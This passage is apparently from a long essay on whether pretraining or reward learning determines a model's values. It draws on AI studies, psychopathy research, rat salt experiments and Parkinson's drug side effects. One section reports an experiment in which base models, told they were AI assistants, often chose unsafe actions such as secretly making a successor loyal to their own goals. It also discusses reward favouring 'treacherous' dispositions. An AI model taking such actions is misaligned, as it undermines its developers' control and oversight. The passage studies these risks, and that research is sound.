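Reinforcement learning contributes about 8 of the 164 bits, or 5%. Byrnes concludes that it mostly favours some patterns a model learned in pretraining over others, and doesn't develop new ones from scratch. He attributes 99% of a model's competent behaviour to imitating people. That is somewhat more than his example supports, though he calls the numbers partly made up.

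For someone who asks such a model for a proof, nearly all the practical benefit comes from the last eight bits, which reinforcement learning supplies. They raise the model's success rate from one in 1,000 to three in ten. The 156 bits from pretraining had raised it from effectively zero to one in 1,000.

But those eight bits would have been useless without the others. A model with random weights would need about 10^50 attempts to produce its first correct proof, and until then every reward would be the same. After pretraining it needs about 1,000 attempts, which a developer can afford. The stages depend on each other, so giving each one a percentage of the credit doesn't make much sense.

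The count also depends on how one describes the task. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. The gain for one step is log₂(9.5) ≈ 3.2 bits. For the whole proof, the chance of success rises from 10^−20 to about 36%, a gain of 65 bits. The same improvement at a single kind of step counts as more bits the longer the proof is.

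### Few bits, well aimed

Reinforcement learning on language models often produces large gains at a task within a few hundred training steps, and sometimes within ten. Reward provides so few bits per token that the method would hardly work if bits per token determined how fast a model improves.

A plausible explanation is that pretraining adjusts the network to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a proof is right. Learning to predict whether an author will write "hence" or "therefore", for example, takes information that doesn't help with mathematics. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the attempt succeeded. If only one in a million of the bits in pretraining bears on the task, pretraining's enormous advantage in information mostly disappears.

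Training a model to imitate its own successful answers tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides far more bits by giving the model something to learn from at every token. This is some evidence against the idea that more bits per token means more progress. It doesn't prove that what matters is what the signal is aimed at, because the two methods also differ in other ways, such as whether failures have any effect.

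This also explains why programs that learned old video games from reward alone needed far more play than a person does. They had to learn to see and move as well as to win. A language model has already learned most of what a task requires, so a small amount of information from reward can be enough. When a model hardly ever succeeds, developers often train it further on examples that resemble the task, and use reward only once some of its attempts work.

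This makes reward efficient only when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour. A few bits of reward are unlikely to build an alien set of values from nothing in place of the pretrained ones, but they could easily strengthen a bad disposition that the model already has.

Goals may also take very little information to specify. A model might store millions of facts about the dates of battles and the products of small firms, and changing any of them would make no difference to how it treats people. A few bits could determine whether it tries to help the user or mislead them. A list of everything a model knows would therefore be little help in predicting its goals. But pretraining supplies dispositions as well as facts. A base model that continues "It's freezing in here" with someone closing the window has learned something rather like a goal.

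### Writing new content and selecting from the old

Suppose someone had to learn 1,000 ten-digit phone numbers only by being told whether each guess was right. The numbers contain about 33,000 bits. Even if the learner could ask perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions and got one answer a minute for 16 hours a day, it would take five weeks. Someone who could read and remember the numbers at 10 bits a second would need less than an hour. A language model that got one bit per million tokens would have to write 33 billion tokens to receive the same information. In this case, comparing bandwidths leads to the right conclusion, that reward is a hopeless way to teach a large body of arbitrary facts.

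The limit has an exact form. If R is the reward function, θ is the network's weights after training and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it received, then

I(R; θ) ≤ H(r₁) + H(r₂) + …

where I is mutual information and H is the average number of bits in each reward. The inequality holds as long as the starting network, the tasks and any random choices don't depend on R, because the weights can then reflect the reward function only through the rewards. It follows that if everything else stays the same, a training run with B pass-or-fail rewards can end in at most 2^B different ways.

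Only 20 such rewards allow about a million possible endings. The inequality doesn't limit how much those endings can differ, so it can't bound the influence of reward. If a base model is equally likely to write as a detective or a murderer, one bit is enough to settle which it will be. Choosing among a million equally likely characters takes about 20 bits.

Even the low estimate for people, seven million bits, allows so many outcomes that the amount of information hardly limits how a reward system could shape a person.

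The number of bits matters less than whether the rewards distinguish the outcomes. Byrnes describes two kinds of nice behaviour a model might learn in pretraining, one that stays nice and one that turns treacherous given the opportunity. If the two look identical in training, as with being helpful and pleasing the rater, even a million ratings can't separate them, and pretraining still sets the proportion of each. Byrnes thinks this is good news for current models, because most people who write nicely aren't plotting anything. He expects rewards for solving hard problems by any available means to shift the proportion towards the treacherous kind, since ruthless behaviour will sometimes score higher.

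The count also leaves out the effect of reward on what a person experiences. When a baby turns towards a face, the choice between left and right is one bit, but it determines which of two streams of perhaps ten million bits a second reaches the brain. Reinforcement learning similarly changes what a language model writes, and therefore what it learns from next.

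## Whether a predictive model of the world already contains values

How much reward has to do depends on what prediction has already done. A system that has learned to predict people could contain values in three senses:

- It could have a concept of what is good, so that it can tell acts people call right from acts they call wrong.
- It could forecast what people will do, including when they will do wrong.
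- It could have a motive of its own, which moves it to bring about some outcomes and avoid others.

A system could understand a value and predict how people who hold it will act without being motivated by it, just as a detective can know what a murderer wants without wanting it too. The claim that pretrained values survive a small reward requires the system to have that motivation, or something that functions like it. The main disagreement is over whether learning to predict can produce it.

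### Values as concepts learned from language

Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that people learn most of what we call human values through prediction. On his account, values are mainly concepts, such as fairness and loyalty, which the cortex learns from language without reward, much as a language model does. People constantly talk about right and wrong, so anything that learns to predict what they say will form these concepts.

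The concepts still have to affect behaviour, and Millidge suggests two ways they could. A person can ask what they should do, and the world model fills in a plan, much as it would finish a sentence. The cortex can also send signals to the dopamine system, so that living up to a concept becomes rewarding and trains new habits.

He thinks innate drives only loosely constrain all this because they rarely provide much guidance. Hunger and pain do little to help someone who is fed, warm and safe decide whether to become a nurse or a monk, so the choice depends on culture. Value can also spread between concepts that people often hear together. If someone likes one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside another, the second starts to seem good too. This might be why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate.

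The account explains how a new culture, or even a book, can change what someone cares about. It's less convincing about how inactive the drives are, because a person who is fed and warm may still badly want status. Critics argue that evolution is unlikely to have left out such a drive. Millidge agrees that status is directly rewarding, but replies that people get it by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive leads to very different lives in different places.

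That reply removes much of the independence from reward, because it is close to the steering reading of the hunger striker. The route through the dopamine system involves reward by definition. Only the other route, in which the world model fills in a plan, leads from a concept to an action without reward, and something must still make the person carry out the plan.

### Preferences as a kind of prediction

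Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, treats wanting as a kind of predicting. It is part of a broader theory called the free energy principle. *What is computational neuroscience?* explains that, according to this principle, the brain has a probabilistic model of its sensory inputs and can reduce the mismatch between model and inputs by changing the model (learning) or changing the inputs (action). A man who predicts warm hands but feels cold ones can revise his prediction or put on gloves.

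In this theory, a preference is a probability distribution P(o) over future observations o. If we leave out a term for the value of gathering information, the agent chooses the plan π with the lowest

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)]

where E is the average over what the agent expects to observe under that plan. Suppose P gives warm hands a probability of 0.9 and cold hands 0.1. If gloves are sure to keep his hands warm, wearing them scores −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Going without leaves his hands cold and scores −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, so he puts on the gloves.

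The formula contains no reward, but P can easily hide one. Take any reward function r and set

P(o) = e^(r(o)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Minimizing G is then the same as maximizing the average reward.

It therefore matters where the 0.9 came from. If P were an ordinary forecast learned from experience, a child who had always been cold would give cold a high probability and try to stay cold. Children don't do this, so something other than observation must set the preferred temperature. If evolution sets it, P is an innate drive written as a probability. Active inference shows that one can write preferences as predictions, but it doesn't follow that a system that has learned to predict will have any particular preferences.

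Byrnes rejects the approach more broadly in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in a sense so loose that it covers every feedback system, whereas a weather-forecasting computer really does predict. People can also want things they don't expect, and vice versa. Finally, the two ways of removing a mismatch, changing the prediction and acting on the world, require different kinds of learning, because later observations show what a wrong forecast should have been but not what the right action was.

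*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that none of his criticisms is both valid and strong, though it also questions active inference as a general theory of agency. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston notes that the theory's founding papers often use phrases like "as if". On that reading, an animal that keeps warm behaves as if it predicted warmth. This may be a fair description, but it doesn't explain how a predictive model would come to want anything.

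### Facts without motives

Byrnes holds that observation provides facts and never motives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines seeing Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that people in the queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join only if they already like ice cream. Learning what Ahmed wants doesn't supply a motive either, since hunters and soldiers use their understanding of other minds to kill.

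But people do copy one another, often with no obvious incentive. Byrnes answers that they copy because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. You learn much the same thing about skateboarding from seeing either person do it, so prediction alone can't easily explain the difference.

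He also gives a mechanical reason. A brain that predicts what a skateboarder will do is predicting sights and sounds. To skateboard, it has to send commands to its own legs, and there is no simple way to translate those predictions into commands.

Byrnes may go too far in saying that human imitation always depends on reward. Drivers in danger sometimes steer straight into the obstacle they are staring at, and police officers have shot suspects who had already surrendered, apparently because they were so focused on the thought that they might have to shoot. In these cases, a vivid expectation seems to produce an action that nobody wants. Expectations about oneself may work similarly. Someone who decides that they were never lazy, and only lacked the right tools, may start to work differently. These are anecdotes, and panic or training could account for some of them, but they suggest that expecting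 to do something may make people slightly more likely to do it.

### People who know the rules

If having a concept of right and wrong were enough to motivate people to act on it, nobody would know the moral rules well and still be indifferent to them. Researchers have looked for people who combine this knowledge and indifference among offenders with psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, shallow emotion and persistent antisocial behaviour.

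Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers. In each dilemma, harming someone would produce a greater benefit for others. All three groups judged harm through physical contact less permissible than harm at a distance, and the psychopathic offenders' pattern of judgements matched the other two groups'. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

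A moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group of 14, and later work qualifies the conclusion. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to separate acts that are morally wrong from acts that only break a convention. They told the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group, so nobody could look good by calling everything immoral. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score didn't predict accuracy, but prisoners with greater emotional deficits did somewhat worse. When Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) combined many such studies, psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.16 with unusual moral decisions and 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. The moral knowledge of psychopathic offenders therefore seems slightly unusual, but far less unusual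 than their conduct.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can also impair people's conduct without impairing their knowledge of how to behave. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) tested a man whose personal life had fallen apart after surgery for a brain tumour in adulthood. He could still reason normally about moral and social problems.

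Early damage seems to impair moral judgment more than adult damage does. Steven Anderson and others (1999) described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems as young children do, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Bradley Taber-Thomas and others (2014) found a similar contrast in a larger but still small sample. Patients with early damage were unusually willing to approve of breaking rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while patients with adult damage rejected such acts as healthy people do. Offenders with psychopathy answered much like the early-damage group, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of Cima and colleagues.

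The adult cases suggest that a person can keep the concept of right and wrong but lose much of the motive to act on it. The early cases pose a problem for Millidge's view, because these two patients grew up among people who talked about right and wrong but didn't gain an ordinary grasp of it. One explanation is that a child who doesn't care how others feel pays less attention to morality and so learns less about it.

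None of this isolates the role of reward, however. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly from antisocial behaviour, so researchers who study psychopaths are selecting people who break rules. Psychopathy also affects attention and fear, and nobody has traced it to a particular innate drive. Prisoners who have been interviewed for years may also have learned which answers people expect, so the dilemmas may partly measure how well they predict those answers. Byrnes claims that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care only make them better at faking it, but he offers no data.

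The brain injuries are even less like a change in reward. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is part of the learning subsystem, leaves the steering subsystem intact. It probably destroys some learned values, or the ability to use them in decisions, which is more like deleting part of a value function than rewriting a reward function.

Millidge's account is consistent with the adult cases, since it already requires something to connect a concept to behaviour, and that connection could break. But if a person can lose the connection and keep the concept, a human world model doesn't contain motives just because it contains moral concepts.

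### When the forecast is also the behaviour

A base model has no separate system for acting. A program picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model predicts. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If people write a certain word in a certain context in the pretraining data, the model tends to write that word there too, without needing a desire to copy them.

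Suppose that in a story, an old man slips on the ice in front of a woman called Anna. If people who write such stories have Anna help him up 80% of the time, a good base model will have her help in about 80% of its continuations. A person could make the same forecast and still walk past the old man. But the model acts by writing the text it predicts, and that text can have effects outside a story. If a program sends whatever emails the model writes, then when the model predicts a kind email, the program sends it.

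Byrnes accepts that a model that learns human behaviour also acquires something like human desires, because those desires produced the behaviour. Someone who writes to comfort a friend has that aim throughout the letter. To predict the letter well, a model has to keep track of the aim, and when the model writes, its output is directed at that aim too.

A base model that predicts what well-meaning people would write behaves in well-meaning ways without any reward. This repairs a weak step in the claim under test, the step from knowing human values to having them. In a base model, prediction can turn knowledge of values into behaviour, which it does only weakly, if at all, in human brains. Psychopaths are therefore poor evidence about language models, since whatever keeps their knowledge of values from guiding their conduct may have no counterpart in a base model.

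The aims, however, belong to whichever character the model is writing. Pretraining gives it no reason to prefer kind characters to cruel ones, because it has to predict both. In simplified form, the probability of the next token is

P(next | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next | c, text)

where c ranges over the characters who might be speaking and Σ adds up their contributions. The network needn't calculate this sum explicitly, but the formula shows how quickly its behaviour can change. Say the text so far makes it 90% likely that the speaker is kind and 10% likely that the speaker is cruel. Then the speaker makes a sneering remark that a cruel person is ten times as likely to make. The odds go from 9:1 in favour of kindness to 9:10, and the chance that the speaker is cruel rises to 53%. Few people's values change this much in one sentence.

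If this is right, a base model has many motives, none of which is reliably its own. Byrnes then has less reason to be reassured by the fact that most people who write nicely have good intentions. He himself notes that training text includes a lot of fiction and other material that isn't ordinary human behaviour, and that models don't always generalize as a person would.

### Concepts and forecasts in base models

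There is good evidence that base models have moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions (post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining). They looked for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios involving that concern and subtracted the average over other scenarios. The result was a direction in the model's activity that they could use to measure new text.

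The researchers applied the measurement to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. It separated the posts in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, though the gaps ranged from a faint 0.16 standard deviations to a clear 0.71. Post-training strengthened some of the concepts and weakened others, but the base models already had them. When the researchers added the direction for a concern to a model's activity, the model endorsed that concern more strongly on a questionnaire. The concepts can therefore affect what a model says, but this doesn't show that the model cares about those concerns.

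A base model may also contain more moral knowledge than its answers suggest. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models by asking them to judge claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The smallest Llama model did barely better than chance. The researchers then used an algorithm that looks for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. The algorithm used no human labels, yet its labels agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time in every model, which was better than the chatbot versions did when asked directly.

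The method raised one model's score from 67% to 96% on everyday moral questions from a second test, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two events is more pleasant. The labels came from crowdworkers, so a high score means that the model has learned what that group thinks.

A model's concepts of value may also differ somewhat from human ones. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In both versions, the internal measure of a sentence's morality correlated with the measures of grammaticality and economic value. A reward that strengthened such a mixed concept of "good" could make a model's writing more grammatical as well as improving its conduct.

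Base models also predict people's behavior better than the chatbots made from them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model assigned to those responses. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models. Many of the experiments, such as one in which participants judge whether "bunkpunk" is a word, have little to do with values.

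In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied situations where people's motives matter more. They compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price or choosing whether to trust a seller who may be lying. Base models predicted better in 213 comparisons and post-trained models in 22. Giving both models the same prompt format reduced the base models' advantage to about five to one.

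Post-trained models won about four times as often as base models in games with only one round, and they also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a model towards textbook behaviour or behaviour that people approve of. This works well until the players have a history, when they start to retaliate, bluff and hold grudges.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how far a post-trained model's predictions of what people will do can differ from what it says it would do. The researchers described someone who witnesses a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the criminal. They asked six post-trained models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always said that reporting was right, but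 they predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was a friend or relative. The models' stated decisions were closer to what they called right than to what they expected people to do.

A model faces no consequences for saying that it would report its brother. Still, a base model answering the last question only predicts what the speaker in the text would say, whereas post-training appears to have given these models a more settled character whose answers no longer follow their predictions about ordinary people.

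### How firmly a base model holds its values

A base model's own answers about values are hard to characterize. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries about ten basic values, such as security and achievement. Where they compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model's answers varied less, and their average had shifted in a direction that depended on the developer's methods. The base model's wider variation is consistent with its being able to write as many different people.

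It also makes the values of base models difficult to measure. A base model given a survey question may continue with another question instead of an answer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore always began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, so that the model would reply with the number of an option. This training may have changed the model's values before they were measured.

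Post-training can quickly change the views a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during post-training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama base model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and almost reached its peak after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning on a different set of example answers barely changed that probability, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

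Training on people's preferences between answers then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values, so they gave the model little information about which values to favor. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly expressed different values, preference training could change the model's values. Even with the ordinary data, one reinforcement learning method increased support for action on climate change by a non-negligible 0.20.

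These results support the claim less than they first seem to. Training on reward often changed values little, as the claim predicts, but the values that persisted were mostly ones the model had just learned in fine-tuning. A modest amount of further imitation training quickly changed the stances it had learned in pretraining.

Strong dispositions can still resist reward. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama base model until their answers to political questions ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then tried to bring them back to the middle. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples worked regardless of where a copy started. Reinforcement learning failed on some of the more extreme copies, whatever mixture of opinions was in the training data.

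A likely reason is that this method, like the one for maths problems, scores each answer against the average of several. If a model gives the Republican answer 99.9% of the time, eight attempts will all agree in about 99% of cases. They then all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. A pretrained value this firm would be hard to change for the same reason, but the scattered answers of base models suggest that few of their values are this firm.

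The best evidence that pretraining can affect conduct after further training comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on nearly the same text, varying only what it said about AI. Then they told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between an acceptable action and an unsafe one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals. These are the rates at which the base models chose the unsafe action:

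| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added stories covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text in which AIs behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text in which AIs behave well | 9% | 6% |

The models learned how AIs behave from text, without any reward, and behaved that way when told that they were AIs. People wrote most of the ordinary text, and much of it expresses decent values, yet the model trained on it chose the unsafe action nearly half the time. Its behavior here depended more on what it had learned about the character it was playing than on what it had learned about people's values.

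All the models then received the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. So a difference in pretraining can outlast later training, as it did in the reward models of Christian and colleagues. But the model pretrained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs also ended up safer than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so pretrained dispositions don't simply carry over.

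The models were small and answered two-option questions, and nobody tested what they would do in a long task. Their post-training consisted of imitating good answers and learning from pairs of better and worse ones. Neither stage rewarded the unsafe choice, so the experiment can't show whether the good behaviour would have survived a badly designed reward that did.

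## What happens when the reward system changes and knowledge does not

Reward and knowledge normally develop together. But within hours or months, drugs and hormones can change how an adult's brain responds to reward, while the person's memories, language and moral concepts stay almost the same. This is only loosely like reinforcement learning on a base model, because the adult has already learned from decades of reward. These cases can therefore show how much a late change in reward changes someone, but not what that person would have become if born with different drives.

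### A disgusting cue that became attractive

In the best-controlled case, Robinson and Berridge (2013, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. When a lever on the opposite side slid out, it got sugar solution, and when a third lever did, it got nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

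After at least 50 pairings of the salt lever with salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so this state was new to the rats. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but no salt followed. The first time it did, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active.

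The researchers gave the rats the salt solution only afterwards, and the rats now seemed to enjoy it. Some days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they hadn't tasted the concentrated solution in the meantime.

Slow relearning can't explain this. Suppose the salt was originally worth −1 and the lever's stored value had settled at −1 too. In temporal-difference learning, the stored value changes only when the rat meets the lever again and experiences what follows. If salt is now worth +1 and the speed of learning α is 0.1, each new pairing closes a tenth of the gap. After n pairings, the lever's value is

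V = 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

which stays negative until the seventh pairing. The rats approached the lever before they had had even one. Besides, no salt followed the lever in this test, so relearning could at most have raised its value towards 0, and never above it.

The rats must have computed a new value on the spot from what they knew about the lever and the current state of their bodies. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this takes a model of the world. The lever brings the salty taste to mind, and the brain then reevaluates that taste. The rats had only unpleasant memories of intense saltiness, so the new value can't have come from memory. Presumably the innate system that monitors sodium supplied it.

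Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose something simpler. The brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights them by current need:

V = m_salt × V_salt + m_sugar × V_sugar + …

Here V_salt is roughly how much salt the lever predicts, and m_salt is how much the body needs it. If V_salt is 1 and m_salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value also changes from −1 to +1, without any planning or new learning. In support, they note that even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs. They also reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons and found that some responded more to cues for food and others to cues for juice, but all 19 came from one monkey.

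On both accounts, the brain stores what the lever predicts separately from how good that outcome is. The reward from salt itself also seems to reverse when rats lack sodium. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt lowers the activity of dopamine neurons in rats with normal sodium levels, but after sodium depletion it raises that activity even more than sugar does.

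The rats' reward function itself may not have changed. The genome could contain a rule that salt is good when sodium is low, in which case the drugs changed only the rule's input. Either way, the reward for salt reversed while the rats' knowledge stayed the same.

That knowledge helped the change spread rather than protecting the old value. In other experiments that Robinson and Berridge describe, sodium-depleted rats went back to places where they had once had salt, and drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had come with it. But in some earlier studies, depleted rats didn't repeat actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again while depleted.

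### Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease

In people, the best evidence comes from a side effect of drugs for Parkinson's disease. The disease gradually reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, which makes movement slow and difficult. Doctors treat these movement problems with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. The brain's reward circuits also use dopamine, and some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse-control disorders.

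The largest survey is the DOMINION study, which Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010) and others describe in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. It covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada, and the interviewers didn't know which drugs each patient was taking. MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* gives the rates from an early presentation of the results:

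| Current disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

The published study also counted milder problem gambling, which brought the rate of gambling problems among all patients to 5%. The second column doesn't show the effect of taking no drugs, because 98% of the patients took levodopa or an agonist, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. The rate of impulse control disorders was 7% for levodopa without an agonist, 14% for an agonist without levodopa, and 18% for both.

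If the agonists caused the whole difference, they produced a disorder in about one in ten patients who took them. More than a third of the patients with a disorder had at least two. A general change in how the brain handles reward explains this overlap more easily than anything these patients had learned about casinos or shops.

One theory of how this happens uses the reward prediction error. An agonist keeps activating the receptors even when a disappointment makes dopamine neurons fire less, so the brain may partly miss the bad news. Suppose a slot machine costs $1 to play and pays $4 one time in five. A play then gains $3 with probability 0.2 and loses $1 with probability 0.8, for an average loss of 20 cents. A learner that weights good and bad surprises equally will settle on a value of −0.2. If the drug halves the effect of bad surprises, the value V settles where

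0.2 × (3 − V) = 0.5 × 0.8 × (V + 1)

which gives V ≈ 0.33. The machine has become attractive, even to a player who knows the odds perfectly well.

Michael Frank and others (2004) found something like this in a simple choice task. Patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off it learned better from bad outcomes. The theory doesn't by itself explain why agonists are riskier than levodopa. According to Pharmacy Magazine, the two most common agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole, mainly stimulate D3 dopamine receptors. These receptors are concentrated in reward circuits, which may partly explain the higher risk.

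### What happens over time and when the dose is cut

DOMINION interviewed each patient only once, so it can't show whether the drug came before the disorder. A French study avoided this problem by following 411 patients for up to five years. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) reports on the 306 who had no disorder at the start. The estimated chance of developing one within five years was 51.5% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4% for those who never had. The 12.4% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%, since only 55 of the original 411 had never taken one. Higher agonist doses and longer treatment each increased the risk, and levodopa was not strongly associated with it.

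So most patients on agonists have no compulsion at any given time, but about half may develop one over five years. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) warns that the French figure may be too high because the patients were relatively young, and younger people are more likely both to get agonists and to develop these disorders. Age explains little of the gap with DOMINION, though, because its patients were only about two years older on average. A bigger reason is that the French figure counts everyone who developed a disorder at any point, including those who later recovered.

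Recovery was slow. In *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) found that disorders were still common among patients who had cut their dose by more than half. Only patients who stopped the drug completely had a rate that was no longer clearly higher than that of patients who had never taken it. Of the thirty people with a disorder who stopped during the study, half were free of it after a year.

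In another follow-up, *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues found that 54% of 78 affected patients still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years. But only about a third of them had stopped the agonist or cut the dose by more than half, so this is mostly evidence about what happens when the altered reward continues. Of 71 patients who had taken agonists for over a year without a disorder, 21% had developed one by the end.

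The salt lever lost much of its attraction once the rats' sodium was normal, before they had any chance to relearn. If agonists only changed how strongly the brain responds to current rewards, patients should recover within days of the last dose too. Many take months, which suggests the drug also changed what they had learned. A slot machine that acquired a positive value during treatment would keep it until enough losses had corrected it. Those losses would now have their full effect, but a patient who stayed away from slot machines would have few to learn from. Other explanations are possible, since the brain's receptors may need time to readjust and stopping an agonist can itself cause a withdrawal syndrome.

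### How much of this is reward

Agonists also improve movement and can lift mood, so a patient might gamble more because going to a casino has become easier or more appealing, not because the drug altered reward. Levodopa improves movement too, but the disorders were much rarer among patients who took it without an agonist, which suggests that easier movement alone doesn't explain them. Doctors don't assign the two drugs at random, so the groups may differ in other ways, but agonists remained a risk factor in DOMINION after the researchers adjusted for age and several other differences.

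The disease itself does not seem to cause the compulsive behaviour. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* studied 103 patients who had not yet started treatment. On questionnaires, 17.5% showed signs of at least one compulsive behaviour, about the same as in healthy people, and none met the formal criteria for a disorder. An article in Psychiatric Times suggests that people with Parkinson's may tend to be cautious and indulge less in pleasures, which would make the drugs' effect more striking.

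Doctors also prescribe agonists for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland. In one study that *Treatment of Prolactinoma* cites, 8% of patients on agonists scored positive for hypersexuality, compared with none of the controls. These patients don't have Parkinson's, so that disease can't be the whole cause of the hypersexuality. But prolactinomas often suppress sex hormones, which treatment can restore, and normal hormone levels were among the risk factors. The restored hormones may therefore also alter the reward system and cause some of the change.

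Self-control also matters. In a comparison of Parkinson's patients with and without dementia, reported by U.S. Medicine, around 80% of each group took agonists, but 23.5% of those with dementia had an impulse-control disorder, compared with 13.3% of those without. A drug can thus strengthen a temptation without changing the behaviour of someone who can still resist it. This may be one reason susceptibility varies so much. In DOMINION, a family history of gambling problems roughly doubled the odds of a disorder, and being 65 or younger more than doubled them.

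These confounds make it impossible to say how much of the change in behaviour comes from reward alone, but they don't make the change look much smaller. For some patients, raising a single number, the daily dose, from zero was enough to change what they spent their evenings and savings on.

### Appetite drugs, hormones and electrodes

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite, partly through the hypothalamus and brainstem. In a trial by John Wilding and others (2021), 1,961 overweight adults got advice on diet and exercise along with weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their weight and the placebo group 2.4%. Both groups received the same advice, so knowledge can't explain the difference. In a follow-up, participants regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping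 both the drug and the counselling.

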